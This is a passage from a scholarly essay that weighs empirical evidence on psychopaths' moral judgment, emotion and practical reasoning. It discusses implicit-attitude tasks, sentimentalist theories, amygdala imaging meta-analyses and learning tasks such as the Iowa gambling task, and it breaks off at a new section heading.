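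In an experiment with 100 undergraduates, the best estimates were I = .38 and B = .55. After a word for a moral wrong, U was .21, so the yellow word determined the answer with probability .62 × .21 = .13, and guessing "wrong" added .62 × .79 × .55 = .27. The predicted error rate was therefore .40, close to the students' actual rate of .41.

| Yellow word | U | Predicted rate of calling a neutral act wrong | Observed rate |
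|---|---|---|---|
| A moral wrong, such as "murder" | .21 | .40 | .41 |
| Unpleasant but not a wrong, such as "cancer" | .12 | .37 | .37 |
| Neutral, such as "golf" | 0 (by assumption) | .34 | .33 |

Words such as "murder" had a larger effect than words such as "cancer", although Cameron and colleagues had matched the two sets for unpleasantness. This suggests that the students responded to moral content as well as to bad feeling. But the task did not separate the two well. When "cancer" and other unpleasant words appeared in blue, the students called them morally wrong more than half the time. The model could not account for those answers, so the researchers left them out of its estimates.

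Across the first four experiments, 235 participants, mostly undergraduates, also filled in the Levenson psychopathy scale. Those with more psychopathic traits reacted less to words for moral wrongs (r = −.20), and their reaction to other unpleasant words didn't account for this. The relationship is modest. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about 56 percent of people with above-average psychopathy scores would have a below-average moral reaction, compared with 44 percent of everyone else. The essay claims a much larger difference among prisoners. This is possible, since prisoners can have far more severe traits than students, but readers can't judge the size of the difference without numbers.

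Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015), in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, did test people with the checklist. They scanned the brains of 88 male prisoners, 28 of whom scored 30 or more, while the men watched people harm or help each other. When the task didn't ask for a moral evaluation, men with higher psychopathy scores showed less activity in two brain regions in response to harm than to help. This is some independent evidence of an unusual spontaneous response, but we can't tell from lower activity in a region whether a man lacks a moral attitude or is just paying less attention. Yoder and colleagues note that psychopathy involves abnormal attention. Inattention is a less likely explanation of Sinnott-Armstrong's result, since the prisoners in that study still reacted to other unpleasant words.

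### Does a missing reaction mean a missing judgment?

Sinnott-Armstrong had earlier been more doubtful that psychopaths' moral judgment was impaired. In a 2013 review, which Sackris quotes, he and Jana Schaich Borg found no evidence of "severe moral cognition deficits" in psychopaths. A 2011 paper by Schaich Borg and others even suggested that psychopaths make moral judgments and deliberate about them but are not motivated by them, as an externalist would expect.

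The 2013 review and the essay are compatible if psychopaths reach normal verdicts without the usual automatic reactions. But the lack of these reactions shows that the verdicts are insincere only if a genuine moral judgment requires the reactions, and Sinnott-Armstrong's own comparison gives a reason to doubt that it does. He likens implicit moral attitudes to implicit bias, in which people who endorse equality still have automatic negative reactions to members of some groups. Most people would say that such a person really believes in equality but hasn't fully absorbed the belief. A psychopath might likewise believe that murder is wrong without having absorbed that belief.

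In another experiment, Cameron and colleagues gave the task to 63 North Carolina voters on the day of a 2012 referendum on banning same-sex marriage. Among the 34 who had voted against the ban, words such as "murder" and "rape" had no detectable automatic effect. This is probably because many voters ignored the time limit and so made few mistakes for the model to analyze. Nobody would conclude that these voters used "wrong" in inverted commas. Before concluding that about prisoners, researchers need to show that the task worked equally well for the high and low scorers.

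The reverse mistake is also possible, because someone who knows only that society condemns murder might associate "murder" with "wrong". Cameron and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking 58 students to name wrongs they personally opposed. But the most common choices were murder and rape, which society also condemns, so the experiment could do little to distinguish the students' own attitudes from what they had learned about other people's attitudes.

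The students' automatic reactions also did not predict how much money they would want for doing objectionable things, such as kicking a dog in the head. The offers were hypothetical, but responses to them come closer to measuring motivation than reactions to single words do. If moral judgments motivate people through automatic reactions, those reactions should be related to what people would refuse to do for money.

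Even if the prison result is sound, externalists can say that high scorers judge murder wrong but lack the automatic reaction that would normally move them. Sinnott-Armstrong takes the missing reaction as evidence that they don't make the judgment, whereas an externalist would take it as evidence for the second premise, that psychopaths are unmoved. The task measures the reaction, and its results fit both interpretations, which is the difficulty Cholbi raised.

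### Patients who once meant it

The patients with ventromedial damage whom Roskies discusses don't raise one form of this difficulty, because they presumably meant it when they called an act wrong before their injury. Psychologists call their condition "acquired sociopathy" because their conduct changes after the injury.

In *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*, Kennett and Fine reply to Roskies that these patients' normal verdicts come from the wrong kind of test. The patients answered questions about hypothetical cases, often about what another person should do, whereas Kennett and Fine take internalism to apply to a person's judgment about what he himself ought to do in his actual situation. EVR, one of the best-known patients, could list many sensible options for dealing with a social problem, but added that he still wouldn't know what to do. He may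 have had no trouble with moral principles and yet failed to reach a judgment about his own case.

The skin conductance evidence is also less clear than Roskies's argument requires. In 1990, the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues reported that patients lacked these responses when they simply looked at emotional pictures, but showed them when asked to describe what they saw. The patients' capacity to react may therefore be intact but harder to trigger.

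Kennett and Fine's reply also applies to psychopaths, because nearly all the tests of their moral judgment use hypothetical cases about schoolchildren, trolleys or other people's crimes. If only a person's judgment about his own present situation matters, these tests don't establish the first premise of the argument against internalism. An externalist would need a psychopath who thinks "I ought not to take this wallet" as he reaches for it and feels no reluctance at all. But the restriction narrows internalism, which would no longer apply to much of what people ordinarily call moral judgment.

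Roskies is also dissatisfied with the conditional internalist's reply that such patients are practically irrational. If "practically irrational" just means that a person's moral judgments don't motivate him, conditional internalism can't be false, because anyone who isn't motivated is irrational by definition. To avoid this, conditional internalists need a standard of irrationality that doesn't mention morality. The patients probably count as irrational by such a standard, since they ruin their own finances and careers. A comparable standard for psychopaths would be how well they pursue their own interests.

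The patients are also a problem for Sinnott-Armstrong's interpretation of the prison study. In 2018, Cameron and other colleagues reported that patients with ventromedial damage had weaker automatic reactions to words for moral wrongs than people without such damage, but not to other unpleasant words. This resembles the pattern Sinnott-Armstrong describes in psychopaths. The patients also made less accurate deliberate judgments, so their moral judgment may not be as intact as Roskies thought. But if lacking an automatic reaction were enough to make a psychopath's use of "wrong" an inverted-commas use, the patients' moral beliefs would have become reports of other people's opinions when they were injured.

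## Does a lack of emotion explain psychopaths' moral failure?

Patients with ventromedial damage lost their normal emotional reactions as adults, after they had learned right from wrong. Psychopaths seem to have had weak reactions to other people's suffering since childhood. Sentimentalists think this explains psychopaths' moral failure, but they disagree about how moral judgment depends on emotion. Blair thinks children need emotion to learn that harming people is wrong, Nichols thinks emotion gives some rules their special authority, and Prinz thinks moral judgments consist of emotion.

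### Three accounts of what emotion does

Blair proposed that signs of distress inhibit aggression in people, similarly to how shows of submission stop some animals from attacking. Suppose a boy hits his sister and she cries. Her crying upsets him, so he stops. After this has happened many times, the thought of hitting her becomes unpleasant, and he regards hitting as bad whether or not an adult forbids it. Nobody cries when he talks in class, so he doesn't form the same association with talking. A boy who feels nothing when his sister cries can still learn that adults forbid hitting, but he learns it as the same kind of rule as the one against talking in class.

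Nichols thinks that moral judgment needs both a body of rules and an emotional response to the acts those rules forbid. Without the emotional response, a rule is a mere convention. Emotion alone isn't a moral judgment either, since the suffering of earthquake victims upsets people without making them think that the earthquake did anything wrong.

Prinz holds that believing murder is wrong means having a lasting disposition to feel disapproval of it, which he calls a sentiment. Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, explains that someone with this disposition need not feel disapproval every time she thinks of murder. But if she saw a murder and felt no disapproval, on Prinz's view she never believed it was wrong. Prinz imagines a woman named Mary who grows up alone, without moral feelings, and then studies the great moral philosophers, learning which acts violate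 duties and which reduce happiness. He thinks she has no moral beliefs of her own until the thought of such acts disturbs her, and that psychopaths are in much the same position.

| Account | An adult who learned the rules without the feeling | An adult who had the feeling and then lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Blair | Knows that harm is forbidden, but sees the ban as one rule among others | Could still judge normally, if what he learned as a child survives |
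| Nichols | Applies the rules, but doesn't see harm as especially serious or as wrong whatever an authority says | Would come to see bans on harm as conventions, if the feeling has to continue |
| Prinz | Has no moral beliefs and can only report other people's | Would lose his moral beliefs |

Patients with ventromedial damage belong in the last column. Many of them still make the usual moral judgments, which fits Blair's account better than Prinz's. Prinz can reply that these patients still have their emotional dispositions but that the dispositions are harder to trigger, as Damasio's results suggest.

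If psychopaths really lack the feeling, they belong in the middle column. Blair and Nichols then predict that psychopaths will fail to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, so the weak evidence that they fail this task is a problem for both. Prinz can allow that a psychopath might pass by copying other people's answers.

### Responses to another person's distress

The best-known evidence for Blair's mechanism is his 1997 study, which measured skin conductance in psychopathic prisoners. The men responded weakly to crying faces but normally to threatening pictures, such as a coiled snake and a shark's mouth. If psychopaths simply sweated less, or weren't looking at the screen, their responses to the threats should have been weak too.

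However, skin conductance measures arousal, not any particular emotion. A man may sweat at the sight of a crying face because he feels pity, alarm or irritation. The study was also small, and it tested adults, whereas Blair's theory is about what happened in their childhood.

Psychopaths may also be worse at noticing distress. May cites a 2008 meta-analysis of 20 studies, in which people with psychopathy or related antisocial disorders had trouble recognizing sad and fearful faces. If a boy can't see that his sister is frightened, he can't learn from her fear. Sentimentalists can therefore count this as part of the emotional deficit, but May counts it as a rational one, because someone who misreads other people's feelings lacks information he needs to reason about how to treat them.

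Other findings suggest that the emotional deficit is less selective than Blair's 1997 study implies. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) cites experiments in which psychopathic people sweated and startled less than others while waiting for something painful, even though they found the pain itself unpleasant. Their own fear therefore seems weak too, which is hard to reconcile with their normal response to the snake and the shark.

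Larsen considers the evidence that diagnosed psychopaths differ emotionally from other people weak to moderate. He thinks Blair's theory requires that someone could lack negative emotions while keeping positive ones. He doubts this is possible, and says that psychopaths seem to have less fear rather than none. He adds that negative emotions often cause wrongdoing. For example, a child may join in bullying for fear of becoming the next victim. Positive emotions can also restrain people, as when someone gives up meat because she cares about the environment. These are good objections to the theory that negative emotions in general keep people moral, but they count less against the narrower claim that a victim's distress normally makes people reluctant to hurt her.

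### Accidents and frightened victims

If psychopaths respond weakly to suffering, their moral judgments should differ most from other people's when the suffering is the main reason to condemn an act. In *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) tested 20 prisoners who scored at least 30 on the checklist and 25 who scored 20 or less. In one of their stories, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. The story has four versions, which vary whether the powder is sugar or poison and which of the two Grace believes it is. Each prisoner read one version of each of 48 stories and rated what the person did from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable). The table gives the average ratings across all the stories.

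| Version | Psychopaths | Other prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Intends harm and causes it | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Intends harm but causes none | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Intends no harm but causes it | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| Intends no harm and causes none | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The psychopaths were more lenient only about accidents. Young and colleagues suggest that most people blame Grace a little for an accident because her friend's death disturbs them, and that the death disturbs psychopaths less. When Grace means to kill, a psychopath can condemn her for her intention alone. This would explain why researchers who asked only about intentional harm found so little difference between psychopaths and other people.

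The difference was on the border of statistical significance (p = .05), so the true gap could be anything from about zero to 1.6 points. The psychopaths were more lenient on 37 of the 48 stories, so the difference did not come from a few unusual answers. But the correlations don't fit the emotional explanation well. Among all 64 men tested, including 19 with intermediate scores, leniency about accidents correlated only .08 with the affective facet of the checklist, compared with .24 for the interpersonal facet, which covers charm and lying. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but if a lack of feeling made the men lenient, the affective facet should have been the better predictor.

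Young and colleagues accept that attention may partly explain psychopaths' leniency about accidents. Psychopaths tend to overlook information that conflicts with what they are focusing on, so a psychopath who has read that Grace meant no harm may give little thought to the death. Patients with ventromedial damage, who took the same test in another study, judged accidents as other people do but were more lenient about failed attempts to harm. These patients also have blunted emotions, so blunted emotion in general can't explain why psychopaths are lenient about accidents.

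It is also unclear whether the psychopaths judged worse. Grace had good reason to think the powder was sugar, and many philosophers would say she did nothing wrong. Young children blame people for accidents more than adults do, and become more forgiving as they get better at understanding what others believe. If weak emotion does explain the psychopaths' answers, it shows that feelings influence how much people blame Grace, but not that people need feelings to make moral judgments.

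Cardinale and Marsh tried to separate a victim's fear from physical harm. In one of their stories, a stranger in a park laughs at you and you throw a rock at him. The rock either knocks him unconscious or narrowly misses, and he either sees it coming or never notices. If he sees it coming and it misses, he is frightened but unhurt. Their two studies had 39 and 51 participants, mostly women and none of them diagnosed psychopaths. Participants who scored in the lower half on psychopathy judged frightening someone to be worse than causing neither fear nor injury, but those in the upper half did not. Both halves condemned causing physical injury.

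This result is less secure than it looks. The effect of psychopathic traits did depend on the combination of fear and injury, but when Cardinale and Marsh analyzed the fear-only stories on their own, they found no linear relationship between the traits and the ratings. A difference appeared only when they split participants into halves by trait score, and in the second of these studies it just missed significance (p = .052). They suggest that the relationship may be nonlinear, with people who have many psychopathic traits judging in a qualitatively different way. But such a change is unlikely to occur at the middle of a mostly student sample. The best predictor of tolerance for causing fear was again impulsive antisociality rather than the emotional coldness that sentimentalists would expect.

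The high scorers rated the victims as no less frightened than the low scorers did, so they noticed the fear but gave it less weight. This may be partly because they don't find fear so bad themselves. In another study of 40 people, those with more psychopathic traits thought it more acceptable to say things like "You better watch your back" (r = .35) and were less likely to expect that hearing them would make them afraid (r = −.38). Cardinale and Marsh quote an imprisoned sex offender who said of his victims' fear, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." If he meant it, he may have inferred from his own case that frightening people does them little harm. He would then have been reasoning from a false belief about his victims, and he would have lacked evidence about how fear feels to them.

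### The amygdala

Blair traces psychopathy largely to the amygdala, a brain structure that helps people learn what to fear. He argues that it responds too weakly in psychopaths, so they don't learn to associate harmful acts with their victims' distress. Some imaging studies support this view, having found that psychopaths show less amygdala activity than other people when looking at fearful faces or making moral judgments.

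Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, combined 25 studies and found that people with higher psychopathy scores had more activity in a region that included the right amygdala, rather than the expected reduction. The only area with consistently lower activity was the dorsal anterior cingulate, which contributes both to unpleasant feelings and to control of attention. An earlier meta-analysis by Poeppl and colleagues had found less activity in the right amygdala. Deming and Koenigs replicated none of its findings, even though, according to Sackris, the two analyses shared 16 studies.

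The disagreement is partly about method. Deming and Koenigs included only studies that searched the whole brain, and left out 68 in which researchers had picked certain regions in advance. A whole-brain search tests thousands of locations, so it needs a stricter threshold and can miss a modest difference in a structure as small as the amygdala. This could explain why they found no reduction, but not why they found an increase. The tasks also varied widely, from looking at drug-related pictures to lying on instruction, and many gave participants no reason to respond to a victim. Only six of the studies were about moral judgment, which was too few for a separate analysis by Deming and Koenigs's standards.

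In *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, Lenzen, Donges and colleagues (2021) did focus on moral tasks and again reported an effect in the amygdala. They call their findings preliminary, and because Poeppl was a co-author, the study isn't a fully independent confirmation. Sackris also cites Deming and others' 2022 review of MRI studies, in which most results showed no relationship between psychopathy and the amygdala, even on relevant tasks.

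The amygdala findings are therefore poor evidence that psychopaths lack emotion. But Blair could still be right that other people's distress affects psychopaths too little, even if he is wrong about where in the brain the problem lies. Attention is a rival explanation here as well. Deming and Koenigs suggest that psychopaths may fail to shift their attention from their own thoughts to the task in front of them, and Yoder and colleagues describe abnormal attention in psychopathy as later affecting emotion. If so, a psychopathic prisoner might feel little when shown a crying face because he has paid little attention to it.

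### Does emotion make the judgment or help people reach it?

May accepts that psychopaths have an emotional deficit, but he thinks it affects their moral judgment mainly by limiting what they notice and learn. Young children can't attend to everything, and they have to learn about other people before they can reason well in words. Feelings direct their attention to what matters, such as a crying playmate. A child without those feelings misses much of the information that other children use to infer that hitting is wrong. Similarly, a pupil who can't see the blackboard may learn little geometry, but knowledge of geometry doesn't consist of visual experience. May adds that psychopaths are grandiose, easily distracted and slow to learn from punishment, and he thinks these problems could account for any defects in their moral judgment.

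This brings May close to Blair, since both think that children normally need emotion to become competent moral judges. But Blair thinks the boy's unpleasant feeling becomes attached to the act of hitting, while May thinks it makes him notice facts about his sister, from which he draws the conclusion. Researchers could test this by directing psychopaths' attention to the victim before asking for a judgment. If psychopaths then judged accidents as other people do, their difficulty would lie partly in what they notice. But noticing the victim might also upset them more, so researchers would have to measure their feelings as well.

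For Nichols and Prinz to be right, emotion must do more than help children learn. May therefore asks whether a feeling can by itself make ordinary adults judge an act wrong. Nichols found that people treat disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as a dinner guest spitting into his napkin, much like moral wrongs, which might suggest that it can. People who were easily disgusted rated these breaches as more serious and less dependent on authority than other people did, but were no more likely to call them impermissible. Royzman and colleagues could not replicate the difference in ratings with a much larger sample when they measured people's sensitivity to disgust two weeks before asking about the breaches. They also found that some of the effect came from a belief that spitting harms the other guests, which suggests that an inference about harm explains part of what Nichols had attributed to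 disgust.

Other researchers induced disgust with foul smells, dirty desks or hypnosis and then asked for moral judgments about something else. In one experiment, people who felt hypnotically induced disgust rated a case of bribery 91 out of 100 for wrongness, compared with 79 for everyone else. May points out that both groups thought the bribery was wrong. A meta-analysis of 51 such experiments, with over 5,000 participants, found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, and the unpublished experiments showed no effect. With an effect of 0.11, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if disgust had no effect.

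These experiments are a problem for anyone who thinks a passing feeling is enough to change a moral judgment. Prinz has a good reply, because he identifies moral beliefs with lasting dispositions to feel something about a particular kind of act. A bad smell doesn't change a person's disposition to disapprove of bribery, so he has no reason to expect it to have a large effect on their moral judgments. To refute him, researchers would need people who permanently lack the disposition and still make moral judgments. Psychopaths would be suitable only if they lack it completely.

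### Weak emotion or none?

Larsen thinks psychopaths do not lack emotion completely, and he argues that sentimentalists should never have claimed that they do. People who can't process emotion at all lose basic motivation and may become almost inert, whereas psychopaths clearly have desires. He compares psychopaths' emotions to poor eyesight rather than blindness. He proposes that a moral judgment has a direction, for or against, and a strength. A psychopath who feels slightly bad about murder can therefore judge that it is wrong, and worse than theft, but he will feel less strongly about both than other people do.

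Larsen concludes that sentimentalists should expect psychopaths to give normal answers to yes-or-no moral questions and to distinguish hitting from talking in class. Psychopaths should differ from other people in degree. For example, most people think putting blue ink in someone's shampoo is wrong but shouldn't be illegal, while assault should be. Larsen suggests that people may want an act banned once they feel strongly enough about it, and that psychopaths would feel that strongly about fewer acts.

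Larsen says no one has directly tested his view, but some existing results bear on it. In combined studies of moral foundations, people with more psychopathic traits gave somewhat less weight to most moral concerns, as we would expect if all their moral feelings are weaker. But the psychopaths in Young and colleagues' study rated failed attempts to harm almost the same as other prisoners did (2.40 and 2.41). These ratings were well above the bottom of the scale, so the psychopaths could have given more lenient ones. With 45 men, the study could have missed a difference of half a point. Larsen could also say that the checklist doesn't select people with generally weak emotions. His theory is only about such people, and he thinks researchers still need a reliable way to find them.

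He also acknowledges that his view may be hard to test even in the right people. Someone who feels half as strongly about every wrong as most people do may still rate murder 10 and shoplifting 3, because he fits his weaker feelings to the same scale.

Larsen's proposal protects sentimentalism from the finding that psychopaths judge much as other people do, but it also means Prinz can no longer cite psychopaths as people who lack moral concepts because they lack emotions. Rationalists also expect normal moral judgments from anyone who reasons normally, so psychopaths' judgments no longer support one view over the other.

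The proposal also leaves most of psychopaths' conduct unexplained. If all of a man's emotions were half as strong as normal, his greed would be too. If his concern for a victim would normally outweigh his desire for her money, it still would. To explain why he robs her, a sentimentalist has to claim that his concern is weaker relative to his other motives. Larsen declines to say what behavior would follow from generally weak emotions.

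Sackris objects that weak emotion should impair all of a person's judgments. This is also harder for Larsen to answer than for Blair, whose account requires only a weak response to other people's distress. Sackris relies partly on a theory on which there are no specifically moral emotions to lose. On this theory, people interpret the same general bodily reactions as fear, anger or guilt depending on the situation. But even if emotions share the same bodily reactions, different things can trigger those reactions, so a person could still respond less to distress than to danger.

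### A different kind of morality?

In *Introduction to the emotional grammar of psychopaths*, Tovar-Bohórquez (2026) argues that psychopaths live by an alternative set of norms, rather than judging as other people do but with something missing. Building on the work of Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who explains morality through the brain, Tovar-Bohórquez proposes that thought and feeling together form an "emotional grammar", which organizes what a person treats as right or wrong. In psychopaths, the central disposition is "indolent sympathy". They understand other people's minds well, but this doesn't make them care. They can therefore give acceptable moral answers and use them strategically.

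This would explain why psychopaths often act against the moral judgments they express. But so would the simpler view that they know the accepted norms and don't care about them. To show that psychopaths have norms of their own, researchers would need to find some that they follow even against their own interests. A prisoner who refuses to inform on a friend, although it would get him parole, and who despises other prisoners for informing, plausibly has a norm of loyalty. Psychopathic traits were not significantly related to concern for loyalty in the moral foundations research, so psychopaths like this may exist. But loyalty is also an ordinary moral concern, so a psychopath who valued it but cared less about harm and fairness might have only part of ordinary morality. It would make sense to say that he had a different morality only if he also had some norms that other people don't share.

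## Is psychopaths' practical reasoning impaired?

Nichols's argument by elimination requires that psychopaths reason normally. He supported this with evidence about their intelligence and their ability to take another person's perspective, but neither is the same as practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do, including choosing ends, finding means to them and changing course when a plan goes badly. In *Psychopathy, agency, and practical reason*, Wonderly retells a case from Robert Hare in which a psychopath on his way to a party stopped for beer and realized he had forgotten his wallet. Instead of going home for it, he armed himself with a heavy piece of wood and robbed a nearby gas station, badly injuring the attendant.

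The robbery was cruel, but also a foolish way to get beer. If psychopaths often reason like this, rationalists have a candidate for the rational disability that Doris and Stich doubted anyone would identify. Conditional internalists would benefit too, since they need a standard of practical irrationality that doesn't mention morality.

### Maibom's argument

Maibom takes such a standard from Kantian ethics. Kant held that anyone who wills an end also wills the means that are necessary for it and in their power. To will something is to be committed to bringing it about, not just to wish for it. Jurjako and Malatesti (2016), in *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy*, list five requirements that Maibom adopts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. They imply that a man who wills to bring beer to a party must:

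- will whatever is necessary for getting the beer, such as finding a place that has some
- will something that is sufficient for getting it, such as buying it there
- make the means available if they aren't yet, for example by going home for his wallet
- keep his particular intentions consistent, so that he doesn't plan to spend the same twenty dollars on beer and on a taxi
- check that the foreseeable results of his actions are consistent with his underlying intention, so that he doesn't do something likely to put him in a cell before the party starts

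Hare's psychopath arguably met the first three requirements, since robbery does produce money, but he failed the last one. Cleckley's patient Max, who schemed patiently for his release and then got into a bar fight, also failed it.

According to Wonderly, Maibom thinks psychopaths have a hard time meeting these requirements because they have attention problems, overestimate their own abilities and have trouble changing their behavior after bad results. She also thinks these traits interfere with applying Kant's test of whether an action is permissible.

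The test applies to a maxim, the principle on which someone acts. Suppose a man's maxim is to borrow money on a false promise whenever he needs it. He has to imagine a world in which everyone does the same, and ask whether he could will that world while still acting on his maxim. He wills to get the money and, if he is rational, also wills what he needs to get it, which includes lenders who believe promises. But if everyone in need made false promises, lenders would stop believing them. So he would will that lenders believe promises and also will a world in which they don't.

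This contradiction depends on going from willing the end to willing the means. A man who wants the money but isn't committed to what he needs to get it can will the world of false promises without conflict. Kant also rejected the maxim of never helping anyone, because everyone has ends they may need help to achieve and so nobody could rationally will a world without help. Someone who doesn't will the means to his own ends has no such reason to reject that world. A failing that looks merely imprudent could therefore let bad maxims pass the test.

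However, a person can see what an end requires without acting on it. A smoker who wants to quit may know that he needs nicotine patches but never get around to buying them. A psychopath who plans badly may still see that universal lying would leave him with nobody to deceive. To show that bad planning impairs moral reasoning, Maibom would need evidence that psychopaths misjudge maxims and that ordinary moral judgment relies on something like Kant's test, which few people consciously use.

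Maibom herself argues only that rationalists can explain psychopaths' moral deficits as well as sentimentalists can. In Prokopton's *Interview with Heidi L. Maibom* (2024), published by a student philosophy journal, she recalls arguing that the disorder "equally supported" both views. If she is right, Nichols's argument fails, because he needs to exclude the rational explanation. But psychopathy would then give no reason to prefer empirical rationalism either.

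### What the learning tasks found

Maibom's main evidence comes from experiments in which people learn from rewards and punishments. In 1957, the psychologist David Lykken tested psychopaths with a "mental maze" of 20 decision points. At each point, the participant chose among four levers. One lever moved him to the next point, and one of the three wrong levers gave him an electric shock. Over repeated runs, Lykken measured how well participants learned to avoid the shocks. This ability is called passive avoidance because it involves not doing something. The psychopaths more often pressed the levers that gave shocks than other participants did.

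This is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it may seem. All three wrong levers were equally useless for getting through the maze, so a man who wanted only to finish and didn't mind the shocks had no reason to prefer one wrong lever to another. He might have been able to pursue his aims but not had the aim of avoiding shocks. But other experiments suggest that psychopaths find pain unpleasant, so indifference to the shocks is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

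Newman, Patterson and Kosson (1987) used a card game in which the players' aim was clearer. Each participant began with ten chips that were worth money. Before every card, a computer asked whether he wanted to play, and he could play or quit for good. A face card or an ace won him a chip, and a number card cost him one. The researchers had arranged the 100 cards so that the chance of losing rose by ten percentage points after every ten cards. If that chance was 10 percent for the first ten cards, a player could expect to have the following number of chips when he quit:

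| Cards played | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chips | 10 | 24 | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The best time to quit was therefore after 40 or 50 cards. Quitting slightly late cost little, but a player who never quit would lose everything. Psychopaths played longer than other participants, and later researchers found the same tendency in children with psychopathic traits.

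In reversal learning tasks, the correct answer changes partway through. Mitchell and colleagues (2002) showed participants two shapes and told them after each choice whether it was correct. Once a participant had learned which shape to choose, the researchers made the other one correct. Psychopaths had more difficulty with such reversals. Jurjako and Malatesti point out that psychopaths make more errors on these tasks and adapt more slowly, but do not fail them completely.

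In the Iowa gambling task, participants draw 100 cards from four decks, usually for pretend money. They don't know in advance how the decks differ.

| Deck | Winnings per ten cards | Losses per ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,250, spread over five cards | −$250 |
| B | $1,000 | $1,250 on one card | −$250 |
| C | $500 | $250, in small amounts | +$250 |
| D | $500 | $250 on one card | +$250 |

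Decks A and B are tempting because every win is larger, but a player who stays with them loses money. Mitchell and colleagues found that psychopaths chose these decks more often than other prisoners and did not learn to avoid them. But Schmitt and colleagues (1999) and Lösel and Schmucker (2004) found no general difference between psychopaths and other prisoners.

Newman explains such results by the response modulation hypothesis, which holds that once psychopaths are pursuing a goal, they have trouble shifting their attention to anything outside it, such as a growing number of losses. Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, combined 94 samples with 7,340 participants and found a correlation of .20 between psychopathy and this kind of difficulty, or a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of psychopathic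 people would do better than the average person in the comparison group.

As Newman would predict, the difficulty was related to both main dimensions of psychopathy and appeared in emotionally neutral tasks as well as emotional ones. But the results varied with the task, the measure of psychopathy, and the participants' anxiety and race. Two checks suggested publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. Smith and Lilienfeld add that Newman's hypothesis conflicts with several replicated findings and is unlikely to explain psychopathy as a whole.

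Psychopaths do better on some other tests that require a change of strategy. In the Wisconsin card sorting task, participants sort cards by color, shape or number and must work out the new rule whenever it changes. In 2016, Pera-Guardiola and colleagues found that offenders with many psychopathic traits did about as well as people who were not psychopathic, and better than offenders with fewer such traits. It is also unclear how well laboratory tasks predict decisions outside the laboratory. According to PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning*, most studies have used tasks with only two options, whereas everyday decisions can involve many.

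### A failure of will or a failure to notice?

Jurjako and Malatesti accept that psychopaths do worse on some learning tasks, but deny that this makes them instrumentally irrational. Kant's principle covers only means that are in a person's power, and they argue that a means isn't in someone's power, in the relevant sense, if that person has no access to the information that it is needed. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of someone who drinks petroleum because she believes it is the gin and tonic she ordered. Given that belief, she isn't irrational. Similarly, a psychopath who keeps playing cards may not have noticed that the odds have changed.

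Maibom can't reply that other people notice what psychopaths miss. A blind man isn't irrational for choosing apples by taste just because sighted people can choose them by color. Jurjako and Malatesti also imagine a color-blind woman who plays a reversal game on a green screen. She learns to respond to yellow circles and never responds to red squares, because she can't see them. When the researchers reverse the rule, she makes many mistakes because of her eyesight, not her reasoning. Jurjako and Malatesti think psychopaths are like her, and that both leading theories of the disorder support this. Newman thinks psychopaths' attention doesn't move to the new information. Blair thinks they don't form the emotional associations that would mark an option as bad. On either theory, psychopaths never get the information in a form they could use to make a decision.

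Narrow attention can even be useful. In one experiment, participants had to respond to a letter and ignore the letters on either side of it. When a cue showed where the letter would appear, psychopaths were less distracted by the others than non-psychopaths were.

One objection is that psychopaths can notice the relevant information in slightly different conditions. They did as well as other people at the card game when they could see their net earnings and had to pause before each choice. They also learned to avoid punishment as well as other people did when the task involved no rewards. Jurjako and Malatesti answer that these versions involve different mental processes and so don't show what psychopaths could have noticed in the original tasks.

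The comparison with color-blindness is weakest here. A color-blind person can't see red by pausing, whereas a psychopath who needs only to stop and look at his chips could do so but doesn't think of it. His will may be in order, as Jurjako and Malatesti claim, but looking for relevant information is part of reasoning well about what to do. His failure to look also seems open to change. In 2015, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues trained psychopathic prisoners to pay attention to context, and the prisoners improved even on tasks they had not practiced.

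Deliberate attention does not always help psychopaths, however. In a reversal task run by Brazil and colleagues (2013), they did as well as other participants when nobody had told them there was anything to learn, but worse than them when the instructions led them to look for a pattern. Jurjako and Malatesti explain this with recordings of brain activity, which suggest that psychopaths detect their errors automatically but are less often aware of having made them. Their explanation leaves unclear why an instruction to pay attention should improve performance in one task and worsen it in another.

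Jurjako and Malatesti describe what instrumental irrationality would look like. In 1994, Rolls and colleagues gave reversal tasks to patients with ventromedial damage. Some patients exclaimed "they've switched!" and told themselves how to respond, but still couldn't make themselves do it. These patients knew the means to their end but did not take it. Jurjako and Malatesti propose recording what psychopaths say as they play. If psychopaths also announced that the odds had changed but carried on responding as before, Maibom would have much better evidence that their practical reasoning is impaired.

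Empirical rationalists don't depend on the result of that experiment. They need psychopaths to have a defect in the capacities people use for moral reasoning, and failing to notice relevant facts could be one. In the interview with Prokopton, Maibom mentions preliminary evidence that psychopaths don't automatically consider other people's perspectives. If so, a psychopath might be good at working out what a victim thinks when he has a reason to, but otherwise overlook it. Nichols would then be wrong to treat psychopaths' perspective-taking as simply normal.

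Suppose a psychopath judges that he ought not to rob the attendant but feels no reluctance to do it. A failure to notice changing odds doesn't explain why a judgment he has already made doesn't motivate him. To call him practically irrational, conditional internalists need evidence that he fails to act on what he himself accepts, as Rolls's patients did, and the learning tasks haven't provided it.

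### From imprudence to immorality

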